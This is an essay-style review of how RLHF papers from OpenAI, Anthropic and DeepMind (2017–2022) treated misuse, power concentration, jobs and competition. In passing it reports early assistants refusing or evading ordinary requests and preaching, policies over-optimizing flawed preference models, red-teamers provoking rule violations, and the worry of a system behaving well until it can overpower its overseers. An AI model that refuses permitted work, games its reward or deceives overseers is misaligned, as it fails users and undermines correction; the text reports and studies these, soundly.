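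The InstructGPT team also warned that models which follow intentions better are easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation or abuse. The 2020 paper had also listed manipulation and dependence on the technology. The InstructGPT list leaves out job losses, which is surprising because the 2020 paper had raised the possibility of mass unemployment when its work was on summarizing Reddit posts, whereas InstructGPT was trained on requests from businesses. Its illustrative prompts include writing a Facebook advertisement, answering an email and summarizing a customer's complaints, all of which people are paid to do.

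The authors also named uses where developers should deploy language models "only with great care, or not at all":

- medical diagnosis
- classifying people by protected characteristics, such as race
- deciding who qualifies for credit, a job or housing
- political advertising
- law enforcement

No earlier paper in this line had given such a concrete list. The team tested none of these uses, but its finding that bias had not improved is a good reason for caution about at least the second and third.

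The section then compares three arrangements for access to the models, a question that earlier impact statements had hardly discussed. A developer that releases a model openly can do little to prevent harmful uses, so society would need regulation. If access stays with the few organizations that can afford to train such models, most people will be shut out of the most advanced technology. If one organization runs the model and sells access through an API, it can restrict certain uses, cut off customers who abuse the system, and limit how much text anyone generates. The drawbacks of this third arrangement are less transparency and "increased centralization of power", because the provider decides what to allow.

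The third arrangement was OpenAI's own, though the authors did not say so in this passage. To their credit, they described its main drawback directly, and they did not recommend any of the three. They left out two reasons bessafety that a company might choose an API. The company can charge for each use, and, as their own method shows, it can collect the prompts it needs to train the next model. The third arrangement also overlaps with the second, since the few organizations that can afford to train the models still control them and the public can only rent access.

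### Customers who want their users' time

Ouyang and colleagues ended the impact section by saying that whom a model is aligned to will strongly affect whether its net impact is good or bad. The 2020 paper had asked whose idea of good behavior labelers reinforce, and Ouyang and colleagues had already spent more than a page answering that for their own project in unusual detail.

The labelers shaped the model most directly. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, but for most comparisons the team paid only one labeler, so it often couldn't tell where others would have disagreed. The researchers also influenced the model by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases, and OpenAI's customers determined what tasks the model was trained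 on. These customers were not typical of the people language models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards those employees' networks.

A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product. The InstructGPT paper gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximize the time users spend on its platform, which is "not necessarily what end-users want". Labelers could not correct for this because they saw prompts without knowing where the answers would appear.

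This example goes further than the 2020 warning about dependence, which attributed the harm to malicious actors. Here the cause is an ordinary business model, and the training method would work as well for it as for any other. However, the InstructGPT paper presents the point as a caveat about its data, and doesn't list it among the harms in the impact section or say whether OpenAI would refuse such a customer.

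"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" concluded that nobody can train one system that matches everyone's preferences, or get everyone to endorse the compromises. It raised the possibility of building models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but noted that a model that suits one group can still affect everybody else.

### What the conference version left out

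NeurIPS published a much shorter version of the paper later in 2022. The experiments are the same, but the cuts changed what a reader learns about the authors' view of their work's impact.

In the main text of the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues still wrote that investing in alignment was "right now" more cost-effective than training larger models, but they dropped the words that limited this claim to their customers' tasks. They kept the statement that a technique with a high alignment tax might not be adopted. The main text omits the sentence about incentives for future highly capable systems to remain unaligned and the earlier one about incentives to use unaligned models, so what remains reads like advice on getting a method accepted.

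The impact section also dropped the comparison of open release, restricted access and an API, along with the remark about centralized power. The discussion of whose preferences the model serves moved to an appendix. The warnings about misuse and high-stakes uses remained. The paper still answered yes to the checklist's question about negative societal impacts, which was accurate, but a yes did not require the passages that were cut.

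The page limit is the most likely explanation for the cuts, since nearly everything was shortened. Some cuts made the paper more modest. For example, the claim that InstructGPT was truthful and informative "about twice as often" as GPT-3 became "more often". Still, the passages on incentives and on control of the technology were cut before the results were.

### "From a simple market perspective"

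The announcement of January 27 was mostly about a product. OpenAI reported that customers had been testing InstructGPT for more than a year, that it was now the default, and that it was the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that the deployed models were updated versions trained with the same human feedback but a "slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. So the paper's measurements don't apply exactly to the models customers received.

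OpenAI's announcement is more optimistic about the alignment tax than the paper is. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it didn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests, whereas the paper reports that some losses remained. OpenAI also called greater susceptibility to misuse a "byproduct" of training models to follow instructions. It described getting models to refuse reliably as an open research problem, and said it would keep reviewing customers' applications, filtering unsafe text and monitoring for abuse. An API makes these safeguards possible, but the announcement doesn't mention the concentration of power that comes with them.

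In interviews that day, OpenAI's staff were more direct about the commercial side. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. He added that alignment work would "only keep increasing the capability, intelligence, and scope" of OpenAI's neural networks. He presented this increase as a benefit, whereas the InstructGPT paper had argued that alignment need not reduce capability much.

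There was some evidence for the claim about the market. According to VentureBeat, about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT before it became the default, which means that many customers had chosen to switch. Unlike labelers' ratings, this shows what people wanted for their own purposes, but it doesn't show that they wanted safety. Kahn thought that most businesses look for safety and trustworthiness once a model performs well enough, but a customer could equally have switched because InstructGPT answered the question instead of listing more questions. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike acknowledged that the model could still produce toxic or biased text on request and needed guardrails.

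People outside OpenAI noticed the capability effect at once. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that RLHF would probably become a standard method for many tasks. A former MIT Media Lab member called InstructGPT "fantastic work" in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post on a lab alumni site. He or she wrote that beyond the alignment angle, "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because the model performed equally well with about a hundredth of the parameters. This holds for labelers' preferences but not for the academic tests, where the small model was far behind.

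The same post proposed separating the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the human data that OpenAI had collected. The paper does this only partly. The largest InstructGPT model won 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. But InstructGPT was also trained on human rankings, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the extra paid judgments. The difference mattered in practice to a developer that wanted to copy InstructGPT, because OpenAI had published the algorithm but not its customers' prompts.

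## 2022: how Anthropic and DeepMind described their assistants

Ouyang and colleagues had put off training InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic addressed that problem in its first assistant trained with RLHF, published in April 2022. DeepMind published two question-answering systems the same year, and in December Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from an AI model.

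### Separate data for help and harm

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For the first, workers chatted with a model, asked it for help with any text-based task, and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the second, they red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to provoke it into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) to favor the less harmful one.

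Anthropic's researchers didn't define "helpful" or "harmless" and let the crowdworkers who compared replies use their own judgment. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Workers also often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, so they evidently didn't check much.

The comparisons came in three batches, as the model that workers talked to improved.

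| Model in the conversation | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model trained to behave as if it had Askell and colleagues' prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a preference model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The team replaced its models weekly in response to over-optimization. It had split its data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, that preference model scored the policy higher than the other one did. The researchers thought the preference models were unreliable at high scores because their training data contained few very good replies. So they had workers talk to the newest RLHF models, added the resulting comparisons to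 the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies from scratch.

To check that this helped, they trained two assistants on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only the first batch and the other using equal parts of all three. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is a capability effect, since the same number of judgments produced a better assistant. It also favors a developer that always has people talking to its latest model.

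### Bonuses for large models, taxes for small ones

According to the abstract, alignment training "improves performance on almost all NLP [natural language processing] evaluations". The team tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on school and university exam questions, trivia, and completing passages and stories. Without worked examples in the prompt, the small models did worse after RLHF, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better on every test except one on trivia. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before RLHF. Losses turned into gains at around 10 billion parameters.

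Bai and colleagues called the losses "alignment taxes" and the gains "alignment bonuses", and they found the same pattern in programming. When they applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that included almost no code, the larger models solved more programming problems. The gain was modest, and putting a couple of examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

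The experiment may exaggerate the difference between small and large models for two reasons. Nearly all the human feedback was on replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited large models best. The team also listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

Anthropic's claim of "essentially no cost to performance" is well supported for the abilities the team tested, but not for language models in general. Its tests did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT had lost the most. Both projects used HellaSwag, and Anthropic's large models improved on it without the pretraining text that OpenAI had needed to mix in.

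Bai and colleagues also found a pattern that may explain why RLHF seldom damaged the large models. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. This is expected if training makes only small changes, because the reward then grows in proportion to the change and the divergence in proportion to its square. They suggested that in this range RLHF might be directing the model towards things it could already do, rather than teaching it new skills. OpenAI had said much the same about InstructGPT.

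### What harmlessness cost

Training assistants to be harmless made them less helpful. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Early assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness, and because workers collecting the harmlessness data had always picked the more harmful reply, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help.

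When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred an assistant trained only to be helpful over one also trained to be harmless. Bai and colleagues expected some tension between the two goals to remain, writing that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" concluded in its introduction that "there's little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". Its discussion suggested that alignment training might soon become part of what people mean by a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many uses. Ouyang and colleagues had worried that an alignment tax, a loss of performance caused by alignment training, would discourage adoption. If the training improves performance instead, developers will adopt it out of self-interest. But the paper's experiments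 support this argument mainly for training in helpfulness. A developer who cares only about a useful product has a reason to leave out harmlessness training, and the purely helpful models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

Anthropic also concluded from the difference between small and large models that researchers may have needed models near the state of the art to learn the right lessons about alignment. The results support this, since a team with only small models would have concluded that alignment makes models worse. The conclusion is also convenient for a company that trains large models in order to study their safety.

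Anthropic's researchers were more careful about how good the assistant was. Workers preferred its replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, but the researchers thought many of the prompts were "softball questions". When they asked it whether five is greater than seven, it said yes and defended the answer. They worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface", and had studied average behavior rather than the worst case. They made no recommendation about releasing the assistant, and wrote that how and when to deploy such systems was a harder question than whether to align them.

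### A safety commons

Bai and colleagues devoted a section of their discussion to sharing data, which the OpenAI papers had hardly touched. They published their helpfulness comparisons and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. They complained that private companies decide how AI should behave "in an opaque manner", under structures that give power to people with a financial interest. As one alternative, they suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality set of preferences and involve more of society in its decisions.

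They also regretted that sharing data did not seem to be standard practice among alignment researchers, "as evidenced by some recent work". They wrote that one reason organizations might give for secrecy was that the data came from users and was private. They named nobody, but the description fits InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on customers' prompts. They proposed keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and publishing it to create a "safety commons". They warned that if alignment became tied to "commercial moats", meaning advantages that protect a company from its competitors, the whole AI ecosystem could become less safe.

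Anthropic's case for openness has a weak point. Its researchers accepted that language models can do harm but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". On the next page, in the broader-impact section, they warned that anyone who can optimize for harmlessness can "flip the sign" and produce a harmful system, citing the 2019 bug as an example. The harmlessness data records which of two replies is more harmful, so it would be useful to someone who wanted to do that. There may still be good reasons to publish the data, but the researchers didn't weigh them against this risk in the paper.

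The other misuses they listed were censorship, fraud and misinformation. They also found "straightforward commercial use-cases" worrying, especially where companies optimize a model for persuasion or user engagement. Ouyang and colleagues had mentioned engagement only as a caveat about their customers.

Anthropic's "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that the broadest effect of such work might be cultural. Its main measurement ranked models and professional writers on the Elo scale used in chess. The paper raises the concern that such comparisons trivialize language, "the core medium of culture and society", and that large models could unpredictably magnify some parts of culture and shrink others. The paper's experiments don't test either concern.

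### GopherCite: answers with a quotation

A month earlier, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) had presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which is based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the pages it gets back, and writes an answer with a quotation as evidence. Software restricts the quotation to text that appears in the source, so the system can't invent it. Labelers judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by the evidence, and which of two answers they preferred. The team trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it for reinforcement learning and to select the best of up to 64 answers. In two tests of just over 100 questions each, labelers found 80% of answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported,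 and 67% of answers to questions from the Reddit forum that WebGPT also used. When the system said "I don't know" to the 30% of questions where its answers scored lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

Menick and colleagues wrote that answers are easier to check when the evidence is shown with them. Labelers need less time, and users get "a qualitatively different level of trust" in the answers. Nakano and colleagues had seen this added trust as a risk in WebGPT, because references also make wrong answers more convincing.

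On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, labelers judged 59% of the answers from DeepMind's GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative, about the same as for Gopher without sources. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues acknowledged in the abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They added that the system could rely on unreliable pages, pick a quotation that misrepresents the evidence, or present one side of a controversy as fact. Like the WebGPT team, they proposed debate between AI systems as a remedy for some of these problems.

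These problems are all faults in the answers. The main text has no broader-impact section and doesn't discuss deliberate misuse, although a system that finds authentic quotations for false claims would be useful to a propagandist. The team also didn't say whether GopherCite was ready for public use. They called quotation "just one tool towards trustworthy language agents" and wrote that overcoming its limits would take significant research.

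### Sparrow: 23 rules and two reward models

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) extended this work to conversation. Their assistant, Sparrow, is based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The team wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Some labelers compared replies, while others received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. The team trained one reward model to predict labelers' preferences and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, then used both in reinforcement learning. For each reply, Sparrow drafts eight candidates, half of them with evidence from Google Search, and sends the one the two models rate highest. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, labelers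 found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

The rules made the labeling more precise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between two labelers was 0.53 when they judged whether a conversation had broken any specific rule, and 0.37 when they judged only whether it was harmful. Specific rules also helped labelers notice problems they would otherwise have overlooked, such as financial advice.

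Despite the 8% average, training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. One likely reason is that the team collected less data on these rules to spare labelers from upsetting material. When the researchers trained a version on preferences alone, people liked its replies more but it broke more rules, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict.

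Sparrow can also follow every rule and still be biased. For example, it might never say that women make bad scientists, but rarely mention a woman when someone asks about notable scientists. On one test with questions that could not be answered from the text provided, reinforcement learning raised the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means that the model always picks the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the trained model saying "I don't know" less often, because when it guessed instead, it tended to pick the stereotype.

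Glaese and colleagues saw two main benefits in their approach. Rules in plain language could let users and affected groups help decide how an assistant should behave. And since dialogue allows questions and corrections, assistants might one day help people supervise other AI systems. To show why people need such help, they described their own discussion of a conversation in which Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male". One author objected to the wrong thing, a second corrected the first, and a third pointed out a flaw that both had missed.

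In a short broader-impact section, the DeepMind team wrote that its methods "could be used to enforce harmful rules as easily as beneficial ones". To prevent harm, developers would have to decide who controls the rules, whether the people affected share that control, and whether they can see which rules apply. Askell and colleagues had similarly written that alignment could serve any set of values, but the DeepMind team's point is more practical because an outsider could ask to read a list of rules. The team had written its own rules with the help of published research and a company lawyer, and said that future systems would need wider participation.

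Glaese and colleagues were also clearer than Menick and colleagues about readiness for use, writing that their rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". When labelers tried to provoke any kind of harm, rather than make the model break one particular rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations produced a harm that no rule covered.

### Written principles in place of human harm labels

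People judged Sparrow's responses against a set of rules. In *Constitutional AI*, published that December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had an AI model do the judging, using similar principles.

Anthropic's researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. In the first stage, they sent it requests designed to provoke harmful replies. They then told it to criticize its reply using a principle drawn at random from 16 they had written, and to rewrite the reply based on that criticism. They repeated this for several rounds, drawing a new principle each time. One request was the question about stealing from a grocery store that OpenAI had put to InstructGPT. The assistant first recommended going when the store was busy and taking small items. After one round, it advised against theft and suggested food banks. Its later criticisms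 were less sensible. In the fourth, it said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. But the rewritten replies were generally less harmful, and the researchers trained a fresh language model on them.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a language model replaces the human labelers in judging harm. The new model writes two replies to a provocative request. Another language model chooses between them using a principle, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and its choice becomes a training label. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI judgments about harm and 135,296 judgments about helpfulness, all made by people, then ran reinforcement learning as before. People had also written more than 42,000 of the provocative requests.

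Workers rated the new assistant as less harmful, for a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harm labels. It was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. The team acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely even. It had told workers in these tests to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless, while the workers who labeled the older training data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. When trained for too long, the new assistant became preachy or ended its replies by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

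### Cheaper control and fewer witnesses

Bai and colleagues wanted to reduce human labeling partly for safety reasons, including that people may need AI help to supervise systems that surpass them. A short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels. Their practical reason was that researchers who changed their minds about how an assistant should behave could rewrite a principle instead of collecting new labels. They gave no figure for the savings, but claimed in their abstract that their methods allow more precise control "with far fewer human labels".

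"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" says in its section on future work that its methods "lower the barrier to experimentation", which would help researchers study how different behaviors interact. The broader-impact section that follows describes the same lower barrier as a risk. It says that moving from prompts to RLHF to constitutional methods lowers "the barrier to training AI models that behave in ways their creators intend", and so makes it easier "to train pernicious systems". It adds that the method's first stage may be especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning, which is hard to run on large models. Anthropic also published the principles and many of the prompts, and the paper doesn't say whether the risk affected that decision.

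The other warning in "Constitutional AI" is more original. People paid to judge thousands of replies also see what the model does. Without them, it becomes easier to deploy systems that people have not "thoroughly tested and *observed*" (emphasis in original), which could lead to "unforeseen failure modes". Earlier papers had treated human labeling as a cost, while this one also treats it as a kind of inspection. It also notes a benefit to the workers, since fewer people would have to spend their days trying to make a machine say vile things.

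"Constitutional AI" proposed no minimum amount of human testing to make up for the reduced human feedback. It said the goal was to make human supervision more effective rather than remove it, and that automation might obscure how decisions are made. It called its choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and said a larger group of stakeholders should rewrite them before anyone relied on them.

### Capability gains and other developers in the two companies' papers

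From the abstract onwards, Anthropic's April paper presents the capability gain as a benefit in itself and as the reason developers should adopt the method. Four months earlier, Askell and colleagues had listed such gains as a concern. The April paper's broader-impact section doesn't repeat that concern, and opens with the hope that the work shows AI systems becoming "safer and more useful at the same time". In December, Bai and colleagues again described a gain as a risk, but a narrower one. They worried about who could now control a model's behavior with few resources, and didn't mention speeding up AI progress in general.

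DeepMind's papers separated capability from safety less sharply than Anthropic's did. GopherCite and Sparrow were both meant to give correct answers supported by good evidence, so their papers reported improvement as success at the task. Neither paper claimed that alignment raises scores on unrelated tests or listed greater usefulness among the harms. The only side effect of training they singled out was an increase in Sparrow's bias, which the Sparrow paper mentions in its abstract.

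The DeepMind papers treat other developers as colleagues with similar results. Menick and colleagues called the way WebGPT and Google's chatbot LaMDA use search "an exciting, complementary direction". Glaese and colleagues took their three goals from Askell and colleagues but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods didn't address honesty directly. Neither team wrote about pressure from other companies or what those companies might do with its method.

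Anthropic's April paper treats other developers partly as future adopters, whom Anthropic hoped to persuade with evidence that alignment does not make models less capable. It also says they may be holding back data for commercial reasons, which is the closest any of these four papers comes to describing rivals. Relations between the researchers were friendlier than that suggests. The April acknowledgments thank Jan Leike of OpenAI for feedback on the draft, and the December acknowledgments thank Maja Trebacz, who had worked on both GopherCite and Sparrow. The December paper mentions other companies mainly as unnamed "developers" who might deploy a model without enough human observation.

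## What the papers said and left out about competition and faster AI progress

The table compares what eleven papers said about six possible effects of their research. "Stated" means the paper named the effect, even if only in a clause. "Implied" means the paper's argument relies on the effect or leads directly to it. "Absent" means the paper didn't mention the effect where it discussed motives, results or consequences.

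| Paper | More useful AI | Misuse | Lost jobs | Concentration of power | Rivalry between developers | Faster progress towards dangerous AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
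| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Implied | Absent | Stated |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Implied | Absent |
| Menick and colleagues, March 2022 | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
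| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Implied | Absent |
| Glaese and colleagues, September 2022 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

All eleven teams wrote that their methods made AI more useful, and seven described misuse. Only two mentioned lost jobs, and both were writing about summarization. The teams that built general assistants did not mention them, although such assistants can do far more of the work people are paid for.

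A few entries are debatable. The InstructGPT paper is marked "implied" for rivalry because it raises concern about the alignment tax, and Anthropic's April paper is marked the same way because it warns about "commercial moats". Askell and colleagues are marked "stated" in the last column because they raised concern about advancing capabilities, but they didn't say that dangerous systems would arrive sooner, so a stricter reader would mark them "implied".

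DeepMind's 2018 research program is not in the table because it reported no new experiments. If it had been included, it would have been the only paper marked "stated" in the rivalry column, because of its remark on safety certificates.

Searching the papers for words related to competition or faster progress mostly finds passages about other subjects. The 2017 paper describes a reward function that might "incentivize" a backflip, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote that language models are "incentivized" to copy poor examples along with good ones. Neither paper's main text uses "race", "commercial", "accelerate" or "timelines" in discussing AI development.

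### Was the silence unusual?

Three studies of NeurIPS papers show what machine learning researchers usually wrote about the effects of their work. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of 300 statements from 2020 by theme. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and interpretability in 10% each, and labor in 6%. None of the themes covered rivalry between AI developers, and since the themes were drawn from the statements, the subject was probably rare or missing.

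The 2020 summarization paper's impact statement was unusual in mentioning labor, which only about one statement in seventeen did. It was also long, at about 550 words. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from that year and found an average length of 169 words, or 223 for papers on language, excluding one outlier.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest impact statement of the year, at 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues singled out its detailed discussions of misuse, fairness and energy use. Four of its authors also wrote the summarization paper, so a lack of space or of interest in social questions is unlikely to explain what they left out.

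Many other authors wrote very little. About 10% effectively declined to write a statement, for example by calling it "not applicable". The share was 25% for theoretical papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statements.

The team counted synonyms to see whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Words like "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words like "negative" 3.6 times. At least one synonym of "negative" appeared in 80% of statements, but only 37% contained a synonym of "limitation". The researchers acknowledged that counting words is crude. An author who writes that a technique could help hospitals has described a benefit without using any of the counted words.

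They also listed the thirty most frequent words they considered relevant to society. The list includes "privacy", "bias", "fairness", "robustness" and "safety", but no word for competition or the speed of progress. This shows only that the subject was not among the standard ones, and someone may still have raised it.

The third study, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, covers 2021, when authors could decide whether to discuss harms. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found discussions of societal impact in 768 papers, about a third of the total, and read a random sample of 231, mainly to see whom the authors held responsible.

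Authors described malicious users in 14% of the sample and warned in 18% about people applying the work in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose. They often left it to practitioners to take care, said that their paper shared the problems of its subfield, or recommended further research. They proposed a remedy in 11% of the 231 statements and had carried one out in five. One proposed remedy was to fine-tune agents on human preference data before deployment, so by 2021 some researchers were already citing preference learning as a solution to risks from other research.

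Faster AI progress doesn't fit these patterns well, because it could cause harm even if nobody uses the research maliciously or misapplies it. The research works as intended, other developers adopt it, and any harm comes from what they all do next. An author therefore has no obvious person to warn.

Ethics reviewers might have raised competition and faster progress where authors didn't. Liu and colleagues read all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. The reviewers' main concerns were bias, questionable datasets, privacy, surveillance, environmental costs and missing paperwork. Some reviewers argued that a paper should not be rejected for a risk it shared with its whole subfield. Faster progress is almost always a shared risk, so by this reasoning it would rarely count against a particular paper.

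Leaving out competition was therefore normal for the field. But most NeurIPS authors did not work at one of the few companies trying to build the most capable AI systems, and most did not cite the dangers of such systems as a reason for their work. The preference-learning researchers had more reason than almost anyone to think about competition, so normal practice is a weaker excuse for them.

### A question nobody asked

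The simplest explanation for the omission is that impact statements are about society and nobody expected them to cover competitors. The NeurIPS organizers offered prompts about a system and the people it affects. A race between developers can affect everybody, so the rule allowed papers to discuss it, but nothing in the rule suggested the topic.

Some of the authors and their employers wrote about competition elsewhere. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that developing advanced AI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. Amanda Askell, the first author of Anthropic's 2021 paper, had co-written a 2019 policy paper arguing that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They knew about the problem, but they seem to have treated it as a subject for policy papers and statements of principle, and left it out of papers that reported experiments.

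This explanation is incomplete. Of the eleven papers, only the 2020 paper was written for a conference that required a separate impact section. The other teams could discuss whatever they liked, and several raised subjects they weren't required to cover, such as who controls access to a model. Askell and colleagues also showed that a technical paper could mention the capability concern in a sentence.

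### A small effect, or an inevitable one

Perhaps the authors thought their work would hardly change the pace of AI progress. The most direct evidence comes from Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper and leader of the team behind the 2020 one. In 2023, he explained why he had worked on RLHF and answered critics who thought the research had done more harm than good.

By his account, most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. So they had little interest in the deeper problems that might appear once it worked, such as a system that behaves well until it can overpower its overseers. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would study those problems and build more advanced methods, such as debate, on top of it.

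The paper by Christiano and colleagues contains only part of this reasoning. It argues at length that human feedback can be affordable, but doesn't mention that its first author expected simple versions of the method to have difficulties with more powerful systems and thought they might prove unworkable. Readers would have learned more about the purpose of the research from those concerns than from the remark about serving complex human values.

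Christiano also recalled that his team had polished the 2020 summarization result until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then started applying it to OpenAI's products. The 2020 paper advises studying harms before using the models in products, but it doesn't mention a plan to use them in OpenAI's products.

He gave several reasons for thinking that RLHF had not sped up dangerous progress by much:

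- It was not yet important to AI companies' revenue, because imitation training worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems.
- As it became more valuable, other people would have developed it anyway.
- Safety researchers were a small share of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so they probably accounted for a small share of progress.
- RLHF made AI more useful without adding much to the abilities that make it dangerous.
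- Holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump later.

Paul Christiano compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and the public would oppose new taxes. His later rough guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

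One author wrote this after ChatGPT succeeded, in reply to people who blamed him in part for that success. He had an obvious interest in concluding that the harm was small. His account is good evidence of what he believed in 2023, but weaker evidence of what he and his co-authors believed when they wrote the papers.

In 2021, someone at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, doubted that people motivated by profit were doing more work on human feedback than safety researchers were, because it didn't seem very profitable yet. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a reader asked a safety researcher why people who cared about safety worked on RLHF if it might advance dangerous capabilities. The researcher answered that human feedback was better than training on automated rewards and hoping for the best, that methods like debate needed it as a foundation, and that it gave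 researchers a realistic baseline for judging those methods. The researcher didn't address how much the work might advance dangerous capabilities, although the reader had raised that risk.

People in the field were discussing this concern before ChatGPT. One of Christiano's critics recalled arguing with others in the field for two years about whether RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. The critic also remembered Christiano thinking at the time that a large commercial effect was unlikely, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on RLHF. The critic admitted this memory might be wrong, but it matches Christiano's own account.

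I find it plausible that many authors thought their effect on the pace of AI progress was small. But that doesn't explain why they left out this effect and not others. Stiennon and colleagues accepted some responsibility for job losses, though one paper on Reddit summaries can't have contributed much to them. Malicious users would also have got hold of preference learning eventually if somebody else had invented it. If a small or inevitable contribution to job losses and misuse was worth mentioning, so was one to faster AI progress.

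### Reasons for a company to stay quiet

Companies also had reasons to avoid the subject. A company that wrote that its method might help competitors and speed up a dangerous race would invite questions about why it did the research and published it. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that researchers may have an incentive to focus on minor risks, or on risks that don't threaten their own interests or their organization's. They noted that more than 16% of the 2020 papers had an author from Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, so a bias at one company could affect a good part of the literature.

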